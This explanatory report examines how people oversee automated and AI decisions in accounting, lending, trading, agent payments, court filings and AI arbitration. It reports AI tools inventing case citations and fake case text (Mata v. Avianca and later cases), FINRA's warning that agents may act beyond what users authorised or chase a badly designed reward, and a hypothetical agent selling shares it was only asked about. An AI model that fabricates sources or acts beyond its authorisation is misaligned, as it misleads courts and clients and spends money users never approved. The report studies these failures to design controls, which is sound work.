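An approval table can't catch an entry that the AI fails to draft. In a case that COSO calls "The Vanishing Accrual", an AI estimated monthly costs from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI stopped recording the cost. The accounting team found the gap only when it compared the month's results with what it expected, which delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the next month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, limits on unexplained differences, and a monthly review of how the AI calculates accruals. An accountant could also check a list of suppliers with open contracts for any that have no entry.

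### What a reversal cannot undo

Reversing an entry takes seconds, and both the mistake and the correction stay in the ledger for anyone to inspect. A mistake is much harder to correct once the company has published a report based on the entry. If the $15,000 accrual had fallen on 31 December, the annual report would have shown costs $3,000 too high. The January reversal would have corrected the ledger over time but left the report unchanged.

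A $3,000 error wouldn't matter to a large company's investors, but if an AI made the same error for 2,000 consultants, annual profit would be $6 million too low. If that were material, a US public company would have to correct its published statements and warn investors not to rely on the old ones. It couldn't undo the share sales or lending decisions that people had based on them.

If an AI records a fraudulent invoice and the company pays it, an accountant can correct the ledger the same day, but the bank may never recover the money. Releasing a payment therefore needs its own approval, even if the accounting entry for it did not need one.

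Reviewing entries after posting is enough only if there is time to correct mistakes before these later steps. A company that posts an accrual two days after month-end and files its report four weeks later has time to find and reverse a mistake. If its software pays invoices on the night it records them, a review the next morning is too late to stop the payment.

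## Credit decisions, trading and payments

For decades, banks and brokers have used computers to refuse loans, trade shares and accept card payments faster than a person could approve each decision. The software usually acts automatically within limits that people set in advance, and customers can ask for reasons or challenge the result afterwards.

### Automatic loan refusals

In *automated underwriting*, software decides whether to lend and on what terms. It combines the application with data from credit agencies, estimates the chance that the applicant won't repay, and applies the lender's rules. The software approves or refuses clear cases, often within seconds, and sends doubtful ones, such as a self-employed applicant with irregular income, to a human underwriter.

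US federal law doesn't require a person to approve a credit refusal, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require the lender to give reasons. The lender has 30 days to send a notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. A US lender may therefore refuse automatically if it can explain the refusal. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automatic refusals unless an exception applies, and the SCHUFA ruling can extend that prohibition to the credit score itself.

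It isn't enough for a lender to tell a refused applicant that she fell short of a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* notes that the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, says in its official interpretation that a lender can't give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusing an application that has gaps but contains enough information for a decision.

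Suppose a lender requires 350 points and an applicant gets 270. The lender can find the main reasons for refusing her by comparing her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past repayments | 180 | 185 | 5 |
| Share of card limits in use | 60 | 110 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 55 | 25 |

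The letter would list her card use and her time in the job. If the credit agency still lists a large balance that she has paid off, she would know where to look, and could correct the record and apply again. She wouldn't learn from the letter how much lower her card use would have to be.

A lender will find it harder to give reasons for refusing a loan if it uses a complex machine-learning model, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. The lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and two methods may give different main reasons for the same refusal. If the lender can't identify the real reasons, it can't lawfully use the model to refuse loans.

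### Fewer ways to challenge a pattern

The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026, but lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three subjects for amendment, and refusal notices are not among them. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without adequate justification. This is the most important change for automated lending, and it took effect on 21 July.

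The CFPB argues that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, doesn't permit a legal test based on unequal effects. Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, called the CFPB's final rule "an open invitation" for big companies to discriminate by race, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. Intentional discrimination is still illegal. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns lenders not to drop their own tests for unequal effects, because rejected applicants may still try to sue under ECOA itself.

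The change matters because no one can see a pattern from the reasons for one refusal. If software refuses recent immigrants more often because they have spent less time at their address, each refused applicant may get an accurate letter giving "length of residence" as the reason. Someone would have to compare thousands of applications to find the disparity, and lenders now have less reason to do so.

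Other rules may still require human review. From January 2027, Colorado's new law lets people ask for human review of an adverse lending decision. Anthropic's terms require a qualified person to review every loan decision that Claude makes, including approvals.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

Reasons given 30 days later are little use in share trading, where computers can complete thousands of trades in a second. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule for broker-dealers (firms that trade shares for customers or for themselves) with direct access to an exchange. According to Mondaq, these firms must have controls that address erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds.

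Software makes these checks before the order leaves the firm. If a customer has a $100,000 credit limit and has used $90,000 of it, the software blocks an order for another $15,000. It can also block an order to buy a share at $500 when it trades at $50. To enforce a capital threshold, the software adds up the firm's positions and stops any order that would take the total above the threshold. People set the thresholds but don't approve individual orders.

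### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, on the morning of 1 August 2012 shows what can happen without an effective automatic limit. The firm's order router was handling 212 small orders from retail customers, some of which qualified for a new New York Stock Exchange programme and triggered a defect in old code. According to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

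The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. When the orders stopped, Knight had about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Its eventual loss was more than $460 million, according to the SEC findings quoted by Courthouse News. (The often-cited $440 million was an early estimate.)

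Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry. The router did not stop automatically when the firm passed its capital thresholds, and it kept trading while staff looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. The table gives estimates of how much an earlier stop would have saved, assuming that the positions grew at a constant rate and that the loss was proportional to their size.

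| What stops the trading | Time | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit of $50 million | 20 seconds | $50 million | about $3.5 million |
| A person who reacts in five minutes | 5 minutes | about $740 million | about $51 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Five minutes would be a fast response from someone who first has to work out which system has failed, but the loss would still be about fifteen times as large as with the automatic limit.

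Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

Knight's router ran conventional software, but the same kind of limit suits an AI agent because it works whatever caused the bad orders. But an agent with a poor strategy could lose money every day for weeks without exceeding the limit, so someone still has to review its results.

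### FINRA on agents and supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to the report, member firms most often use the technology to summarise documents and extract information. Existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. One of these rules, Rule 3110, requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision that suits its business.

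The report warns that an agent may act without human validation and approval, or go beyond what the user intended to authorise. Its reasoning may take so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. A badly designed reward could lead it to optimise for something that harms investors. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, and how to record and restrict its actions.

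These are questions for firms to consider, and FINRA doesn't specify which of an agent's actions need approval. In January 2026 it invited firms to describe how they were handling agents (InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026)). Its position had changed little by October, when its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He also wanted firms to have accountable people overseeing AI processes and looking at the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

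That flexibility is reasonable while firms are still trying out agents, but it can let through orders the customer never requested, even with pre-trade limits in place. Suppose a customer asks her broker's agent how much tax she would owe if she sold $20,000 of shares, and the agent sells them. The price is normal and the amount is within her limits, so the order passes every check. To prevent this, the firm would need to check that she had asked for the sale.

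### How a shopping agent proves its authority

Payment companies are trying to solve this problem with signed instructions. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and added support for payments that an agent can make while the user is away.

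AP2 relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records that reveal any later tampering. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the companies that process the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use them:

- If the user is present, she sees the final basket and approves the purchase herself. The agent has a human-approved role.
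- If she is away, the agent has a bounded automatic role. She signs *open* mandates in advance that contain her conditions. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for a particular basket, and the merchant and payment companies check them against her conditions.

The user must sign on a "trusted surface", a screen that doesn't depend on a language model, and the checks must run in conventional code that gives the same answer every time. Both precautions are sensible because AP2 treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

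AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys limited-edition women's trainers. The user allows one style and size, one merchant and a maximum of $200, and her permission expires after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and buys them. The table shows how the same mandates would apply to other purchases.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
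| The shoes for $199 from the named merchant, after 20 minutes | Accepted |
| The shoes for $199 plus $12 for delivery | Rejected, over the cap |
| The shoes for $150 from another merchant | Rejected, wrong merchant |
| Different shoes for $120 from the named merchant | Rejected, wrong item |
| The shoes for $199 from the named merchant, after 70 minutes | Rejected, expired |

The user might have welcomed the $150 offer, but the limit also protects her from a fake shop with an attractive price. When a purchase doesn't meet the conditions, the merchant or payment provider can bring her back to approve it. For repeated purchases, she can also set a total budget, which prevents the agent from making many payments that are each just below the limit.

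A mandate proves that the agent had permission, but the agent could still make a bad choice, such as paying $199 for shoes that the same merchant sold for $120 the day before. The agent also drafts the conditions that the user signs, so if it misunderstands her and proposes a cap of $2,000, she has to notice the mistake before she approves.

### What card networks and banks allow in late 2026

Agents can already make real card payments, but Mastercard's chief executive says the market is in its "early days". The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay service checks that the buyer has authorised the agent, and notifies the merchant and card issuer of the transaction. Shopify's Shop Pay already uses the service. Mastercard has also contributed Verifiable Intent, a product that records what the buyer wanted, to the FIDO Alliance.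 The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, sees Verifiable Intent and AP2 as steps towards a common basis for trust in agents' payments.

Visa is still testing much of the system with its partners. More than 100 card issuers in ten Asia-Pacific markets have joined its Agentic Ready programme since April 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale AI commerce in Asia-Pacific*. A second phase, announced in November, tests whether merchants and their payment providers can recognise a trusted agent and handle its purchases. Participants include the banks DBS, OCBC, UOB and Maybank (Soha's *Visa mở rộng chương trình Agentic Ready*).

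Mastercard and Thailand's Krungthai Bank are also exploring letting agents pay for purchases directly from bank accounts. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Gives Bank Accounts a Bigger Role in AI Shopping* (2026) cites a survey in which more than half of shoppers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let it buy on its own. Financial firms in the Bank of England's survey were similarly cautious about agents that initiate payments.

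### Speed, reversibility and loss

| | Loan refusal | Share order | Agent's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds | Fractions of a second | Seconds |
| Can anyone undo it? | The lender can reconsider, but the applicant may have lost the house or car | Usually only by trading again at a new price | Often, through a refund or card dispute; an instant bank transfer is harder to recover |
| Who bears the loss? | The applicant, if the refusal was wrong | The trading firm, if its own system failed | Unsettled if an authorised agent makes a mistake |
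| Main safeguard | Specific reasons and a later challenge | Automatic limits on each order | Signed conditions that others check before payment |

Knight lost its own money because it had no limit in place, and other trading firms have the same financial reason to stop a faulty system quickly. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant loses much less, only some interest, while the applicant may lose a home. The law therefore has to give lenders the incentive to prevent wrongful refusals that the market doesn't provide.

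It is much less clear who should pay for an agent's mistake. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that in November this was still unsettled for transactions the agent had authority to make. Mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw, but AP2 leaves disputes for others to handle. US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a bank could argue that a charge within a signed mandate *was* authorised. The buyer of the trainers may then have to rely on the merchant's returns policy, which in AP2's example allows 30 days.

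### What stays with people

People still set the limits in all three areas. As in accounting, a person or agent bound by a limit shouldn't be able to change it, so AP2 requires users to approve their conditions outside the agent's control.

People also handle exceptions, such as a borrower with an unusual income, an order above a threshold or a basket that is $11 over the limit. These reviews can be slower than the automatic checks because the loan, order or payment hasn't gone through yet. An underwriter, for example, can ask for another bank statement.

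A company should usually have a person approve each new payee too, because the agent may pay a false account every month once it is on the approved list. Human approval can also fail, since criminals can use AI to imitate people the approver trusts. The National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* describes a fake voicemail in which the chief executive authorises an urgent transfer, and a fake video call in which a familiar client asks to change account instructions. The approver should therefore call the supplier or client on a number already on file before adding or changing an account.

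## Legal drafting, court filings and arbitration

Lawyers may use AI to draft almost anything, and the rules apply mainly when a document goes to the court or the client. Courts depend on people who answer for what they file, because no fixed limit, like the one a broker's software uses to block an order, can show whether a legal argument is sound.

### What a lawyer certifies by signing

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires a lawyer in the case, or the party if she has no lawyer, to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

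According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, to the best of her knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", that it has no improper purpose. She also certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. A court can fine a lawyer who breaks this rule, and her firm normally shares the responsibility.

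Rule 11 doesn't restrict who or what drafts a filing. Partners have long signed briefs that junior lawyers drafted, and an AI can draft them too. A lawyer must still certify the filing by signing it, because software can't make a reasonable inquiry on the lawyer's behalf and then answer for it. However, Richmond (2025) writes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about what the signature means. The rule lets a court punish a careless signature only after the lawyer has given it.

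In federal courts, an electronic filing made through a lawyer's account, with her name in the signature block, counts as signed. An AI agent that could log in to the account could therefore "sign" a brief she had never opened. A firm that wants only people to file should not give the agent access to the account.

### Opinion 512 and the leases nobody has to read

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards the court, to its use. The opinion is advisory because each state sets binding rules for its own lawyers.

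How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to summarise 500 shop leases held by a company her client is buying. The opinion accepts that she may not need to read every lease if she has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of documents and found them accurate. This rule is practical, but a small test can miss a high error rate. If she found no serious errors in 30 summaries, about 10% of them, or 50 of the 500, could still contain one.

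AI may draft court filings, but before submitting them, lawyers must review the output, including the citations, and correct misstatements, misleading arguments and any failure to mention a controlling decision. Lawyers also can't rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. Anthropic's terms similarly require a qualified person to review individual legal advice before the client receives it.

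The opinion also allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for the 15 minutes she spends instructing the AI and the time she needs to check the draft, but not for the hours the AI saved. She is therefore paid for checking, whereas a lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not she checks.

Some courts have gone further than the general rule. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one state's new requirement that lawyers verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

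### From *Mata* to the Fifth Circuit

The first widely publicised failure was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to research and write a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss. That lawyer wasn't admitted to the court, so a colleague signed the reply, without reading the cases it cited. Several of the cases didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them and the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented.

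The judge, Kevin Castel, wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, one of two cases it heard together. A barrister had drafted a homeless man's challenge to his local council and cited five cases that didn't exist. The solicitors who instructed her didn't check them. She denied using AI, but the judges concluded that she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They decided against starting contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator.

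In the other case, the client did the legal research himself with AI, and his solicitor relied on it. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 didn't exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* after finding 21 invented quotations or serious misstatements in her reply brief. The judges concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief, had not checked it, and had been evasive when they asked about it. They indicated that a franker answer would probably have led to a lighter penalty.

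In *Mata* and the two London cases, a second person could have caught the invented citations, but each time that person assumed someone else had checked them. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, whereas a doctor checking an AI's note of a visit may have only her memory to compare it with. More warnings about automation bias wouldn't have helped much, because nobody looked up the cases. A firm could require a named person to open every cited decision before filing and record having done so.

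### Why 2,184 cases are not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 (68%) of them American, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database had 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year.

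Each of Charlotin's entries gives the court, who used the AI, the tool if known, the type of fabrication and any penalty. Many concern people who represent themselves. In a typical smaller case from May 2026, *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*, a lawyer cited one invented case. The court fined the lawyer $1,000, required further legal training and ordered that the client and the bar receive a copy of the ruling. An entry from January lists one invented case, one invented exhibit and four misrepresented ones, with no penalty.

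Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, studied which lawyers file such papers. They more often represent the plaintiff than the defendant, she wrote for the university's Center for Internet and Society. Government lawyers appeared in only two of the cases she examined. The pattern may partly reflect who can afford a second lawyer to check a brief.

None of this shows how often AI invents a citation. The database covers decisions in which a court addressed the problem, and by its own description, which beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces, it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. It contains the lawyers who were "caught in the act", as Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, put it. Roughly, the count depends on three numbers multiplied together:

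cases in the database = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that a court notices and writes about

Very different error rates can produce the same count, as two invented scenarios show.

| AI-assisted filings | Share with invented material | Share that reaches the database | Cases in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 10% | 2,000 |

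The share of faulty filings in the second scenario is a tenth of that in the first, but 18,000 faulty filings would have gone unnoticed, compared with 2,000 in the first.

The growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. More people use AI, judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, and Charlotin has developed an automated citation checker. He may also add older decisions when he finds them. The count could therefore keep rising even as the tools improve. A filing with one invented case also counts the same as one with 18.

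### Research tools that search real cases

Researchers measure error rates by asking a tool a fixed set of questions and checking every answer. Legal publishers sell tools that use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches a database of real cases and statutes and a language model writes an answer from the results. Working from real text should reduce how much the model makes up.

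*Hallucination Free?* (2025), a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited by UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for leading legal AI tools. The study's definition of hallucination included false statements of law and citations to real sources that didn't support the answer. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists would miss the unsupported citations. UNC Law Library also cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeals court decision, as an example of the continuing problem.

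Choosing what to retrieve is difficult in law because a principle may depend on a line of decisions, and a later ruling can overturn an earlier one that still looks relevant. The model may then summarise a real case accurately without mentioning that it has been overturned.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, object that these figures are out of date. The researchers first released their results in 2024, and both companies told Feiner, in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, that their products have changed substantially since. Westlaw no longer offers the technology that the researchers tested. The objection is fair, but the companies' claims still need a new independent test.

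Even a much better tool would leave a lot to check. If a brief depends on ten research questions and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is the error rate for each question.

| Error rate per question | Chance of at least one error in ten |
|---|---|
| 33% | 98% |
| 17% | 84% |
| 1% | 10% |

Real briefs may contain easier questions than the researchers' tests, so the first two rows probably overstate the risk. The last row matters more for the future because lawyers who rarely find an error may check less carefully.

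### Garfield's letters and claim forms

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. LegalTechTalk's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, which reprints the regulator's announcement, describes it as the first purely AI-based firm the SRA has authorised.

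A freelancer with an unpaid bill would use it like this:

1. She uploads the invoice and the contract.
2. The software assesses whether she has a viable claim. It checks company records and whether she is still within the legal time limit for suing.
3. It drafts a polite reminder, which costs £2, and later a formal letter threatening court action.
4. If the customer still doesn't pay, it prepares the claim form and the other court papers.
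5. It drafts replies to the customer's responses and guides her through the process up to trial.

The client must approve every action the AI takes, according to The Law Reporters' *The World's First AI-Driven Law Firm Approved in England and Wales*. Garfield's role is therefore human-approved, but by the client rather than a lawyer. In the terms used here, she is a qualified reviewer for the facts but not for the law. She knows whether she finished the work, what price she agreed and whether part of the money has arrived, but she probably can't tell whether the claim form names the right legal entity or whether the interest is correct.

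Three further safeguards cover the legal side. The AI can't propose case law, as The Legal AI Index notes, so it can't repeat the mistake in *Mata*. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's output. When the firm launched, Young planned to check every output himself and move to checking samples later.

The ban on case law has little effect here, since most claims for an unpaid invoice depend on documents and dates. It matters more when the customer raises a legal defence. Law Gazette reported on Garfield's first court victory, in June 2026, when a freelancer won £7,000 from a hospitality business at Wandsworth County Court. Garfield used AI to prepare the letters and court papers and helped her contest a counterclaim. Shortly before the trial, the firm instructed a junior barrister, who argued the case at the three-hour hearing.

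The firm said its clients had started more than 600 claims in just over a year, according to Slaughter and May's article on the case. That is a little over two per working day, so one solicitor could probably still read every claim form. At ten times that volume, the firm would have to check a sample instead. Sampling works well for faults that recur. If the software miscalculated interest in every claim, a sample of ten would reveal it, but it would probably miss a wrong company name in one claim out of 200.

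The SRA took eight months to approve Garfield, a process Young described to Legal Futures as "very exhaustive" (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). The regulator has not published error rates for Garfield's documents, and one court victory is weak evidence about the other 600 claims.

### Whose litigation is it?

English law reserves certain legal work, including the *conduct of litigation*, for authorised people. Conducting litigation includes starting court proceedings, and doing it without authorisation is a crime under the Legal Services Act 2007. Garfield is authorised as a firm, but its AI does much of the work. A dispute over an unpaid legal bill has made it clearer how much of that work a solicitor can delegate.

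The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover about £50,000 in fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. *A sigh of relief* (Skelton, 2026) explains that the head of commercial litigation at Goldsmith Bowers signed the particulars of claim, the document that sets out the case, but held no practising certificate.

In September 2025 the High Court ruled that an unauthorised person couldn't conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. The ruling alarmed law firms because many rely on unqualified staff for routine claims. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes fears that ordinary delegation might be a criminal offence. If a trained employee couldn't conduct litigation under supervision, a solicitor supervising Garfield's software might have had to perform the important steps herself.

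On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the lower court's ruling in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others*. An unauthorised person may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised person. The authorised person remains responsible and is treated in law as the one conducting the litigation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, delegation requires "proper direction, management, supervision and control".

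The judgment concerns delegation to people, so it applies to software only by analogy. The analogy helps Garfield because it suggests a solicitor can be the one conducting a claim even if she didn't draft the papers. It also makes her supervision a legal requirement, not just good practice. If she checked so few documents that she no longer controlled the work, the firm would have a weaker argument that she was conducting the litigation. A client's click wouldn't replace her supervision, because the client isn't authorised to supervise anyone.

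Nobody knows exactly where that point lies. LexisNexis (2026) notes that "conduct of litigation" still has no settled meaning, and that Lady Justice Andrews warned that an unauthorised person who is really acting alone may still commit an offence. Courts were still issuing decisions on the subject in July 2026, and the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, issued a report on it that month, according to Gordon Exall's *Civil Litigation Brief*. Garfield would be wise to record what its solicitors read and change, not only that they are accountable.

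### An arbitrator that drafts the award

In *arbitration*, the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The decision, called an *award*, is usually binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that runs such cases, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles only construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone, without witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it.

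The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). Work passes back and forth between the AI and people, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | The parties confirm or correct the summaries |
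| Case summary | Sets out the positions, a timeline and the main issues | The parties comment |
| Key issues | Lists the questions the award must answer | The human arbitrator reviews and edits the list |
| Analysis | Analyses each issue | The arbitrator gives feedback |
| Award | Drafts the decision, with reasons, damages and costs | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs |

Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties agree to let the AI make "a preliminary decision in the case", which the human arbitrator then reviews. That phrase describes the AI's role more accurately than the AAA's emphasis that the AI doesn't decide cases, even though the AI only drafts the award itself. The arbitrator starts with a proposed winner and reasons, which may influence her before she has formed her own view.

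Suppose a builder claims $80,000 for extra concrete, and the contract requires written approval for extras. The owner replied "fine, go ahead" to the builder's email. The AI's summary lists this reply correctly, and both sides confirm that. In its analysis, however, the AI treats the reply as too informal to count as approval, and it drafts an award for the owner. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake at this stage. Once she signs, the rules let her correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but not change her decision.

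The parties' check therefore covers whether the AI understood their submissions, not whether it reasoned well. The check is still valuable because the parties know their own case better than anyone and have a strong incentive to point out omissions.

Before signing, the arbitrator must disclose anything that might cast doubt on her impartiality and review the draft. The rules require diligence but don't expressly require her to open the exhibits or reach her own view of each issue first. She also has little time to work on the issues, the analysis and the draft, because the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. She begins with summaries rather than the hundreds of pages of documents she might start with in a traditional case.

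Mondaq questions whether an arbitrator who checks an AI draft thoroughly saves much time. She does save time when the AI organises exhibits and builds a timeline, because she can verify a date faster than she can find it. The saving is less certain when the AI drafts the reasoning, because she has to work through the same questions to judge it properly. She could reduce the draft's influence on her by noting her provisional answer to each issue before she reads the AI's.

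The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects to her for a permitted reason, such as bias, the AAA removes her and the AI appoints another. A system shouldn't choose the person who reviews it, even though the selection may be only a search for someone suitable without conflicts of interest. The AAA could instead choose at random among eligible arbitrators.

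Parties may also challenge how an arbitrator used AI. Dominic Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a US case in which a party asked a court to set aside an award because the arbitrator had allegedly "outsourced" the adjudication (Sinnott's article on the launch). A party that agreed in advance to the AI arbitrator has a weaker complaint, but that agreement doesn't excuse an arbitrator who signs an award without reading it.

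### Savings without a number of cases

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI arbitrator resolves disputes 20–25% faster and costs at least 35% less. It gave almost the same figures three weeks before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated 13 October 2025. It attributed them to "early testing" then, and its website now calls them "early results". The AAA doesn't say how many cases the figures come from, so they can't yet count as evidence from real use.

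The association's projections imply a time reduction about twice the claimed 20–25%. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that a typical case is expected to take 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 days without AI, which would be a reduction of 40–50%.

Both also depend on the parties acting early. The rules allow ten business days each for the response, the claimant's submission, the respondent's submission and the claimant's reply, and five for the award after the comments close. That is 45 business days, or nine weeks, excluding time for comments and any extensions. Parties who use all the time allowed would take about as long as in a traditional case.

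It is hard to tell how much the AI arbitrator has been used. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* mentions a first official case but gives no details. The AAA told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human arbitrator. That would be encouraging, but the association should publish the number of awards, how many the arbitrators changed, and which side the changes favoured. It could also give some cases to a second arbitrator who hasn't seen the AI's draft.

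The AAA nevertheless plans to expand the tool, and Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, expected it to cover other types of dispute by the end of the year. In March the association also announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of the outcome using "the same reasoning and analysis" as the AI arbitrator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Lerner suggests using it for a trial run. A party could then reword its submission until the simulator predicted a ruling in its favour, and file that version. The human arbitrator is the main protection against arguments that the model weights too heavily.

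### Cheaper justice, and for whom

The strongest reason to automate more legal work is that many people get no legal help. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who led the AAA until October 2026, told Feiner that most small and medium-sized American businesses can't afford a lawyer and that "one dispute can put them under". For a freelancer who is owed £500, an hour of a solicitor's time could cost much of that sum. Without a £2 letter, people in that position would often send no letter, so it is unfair to compare Garfield only with a careful solicitor.

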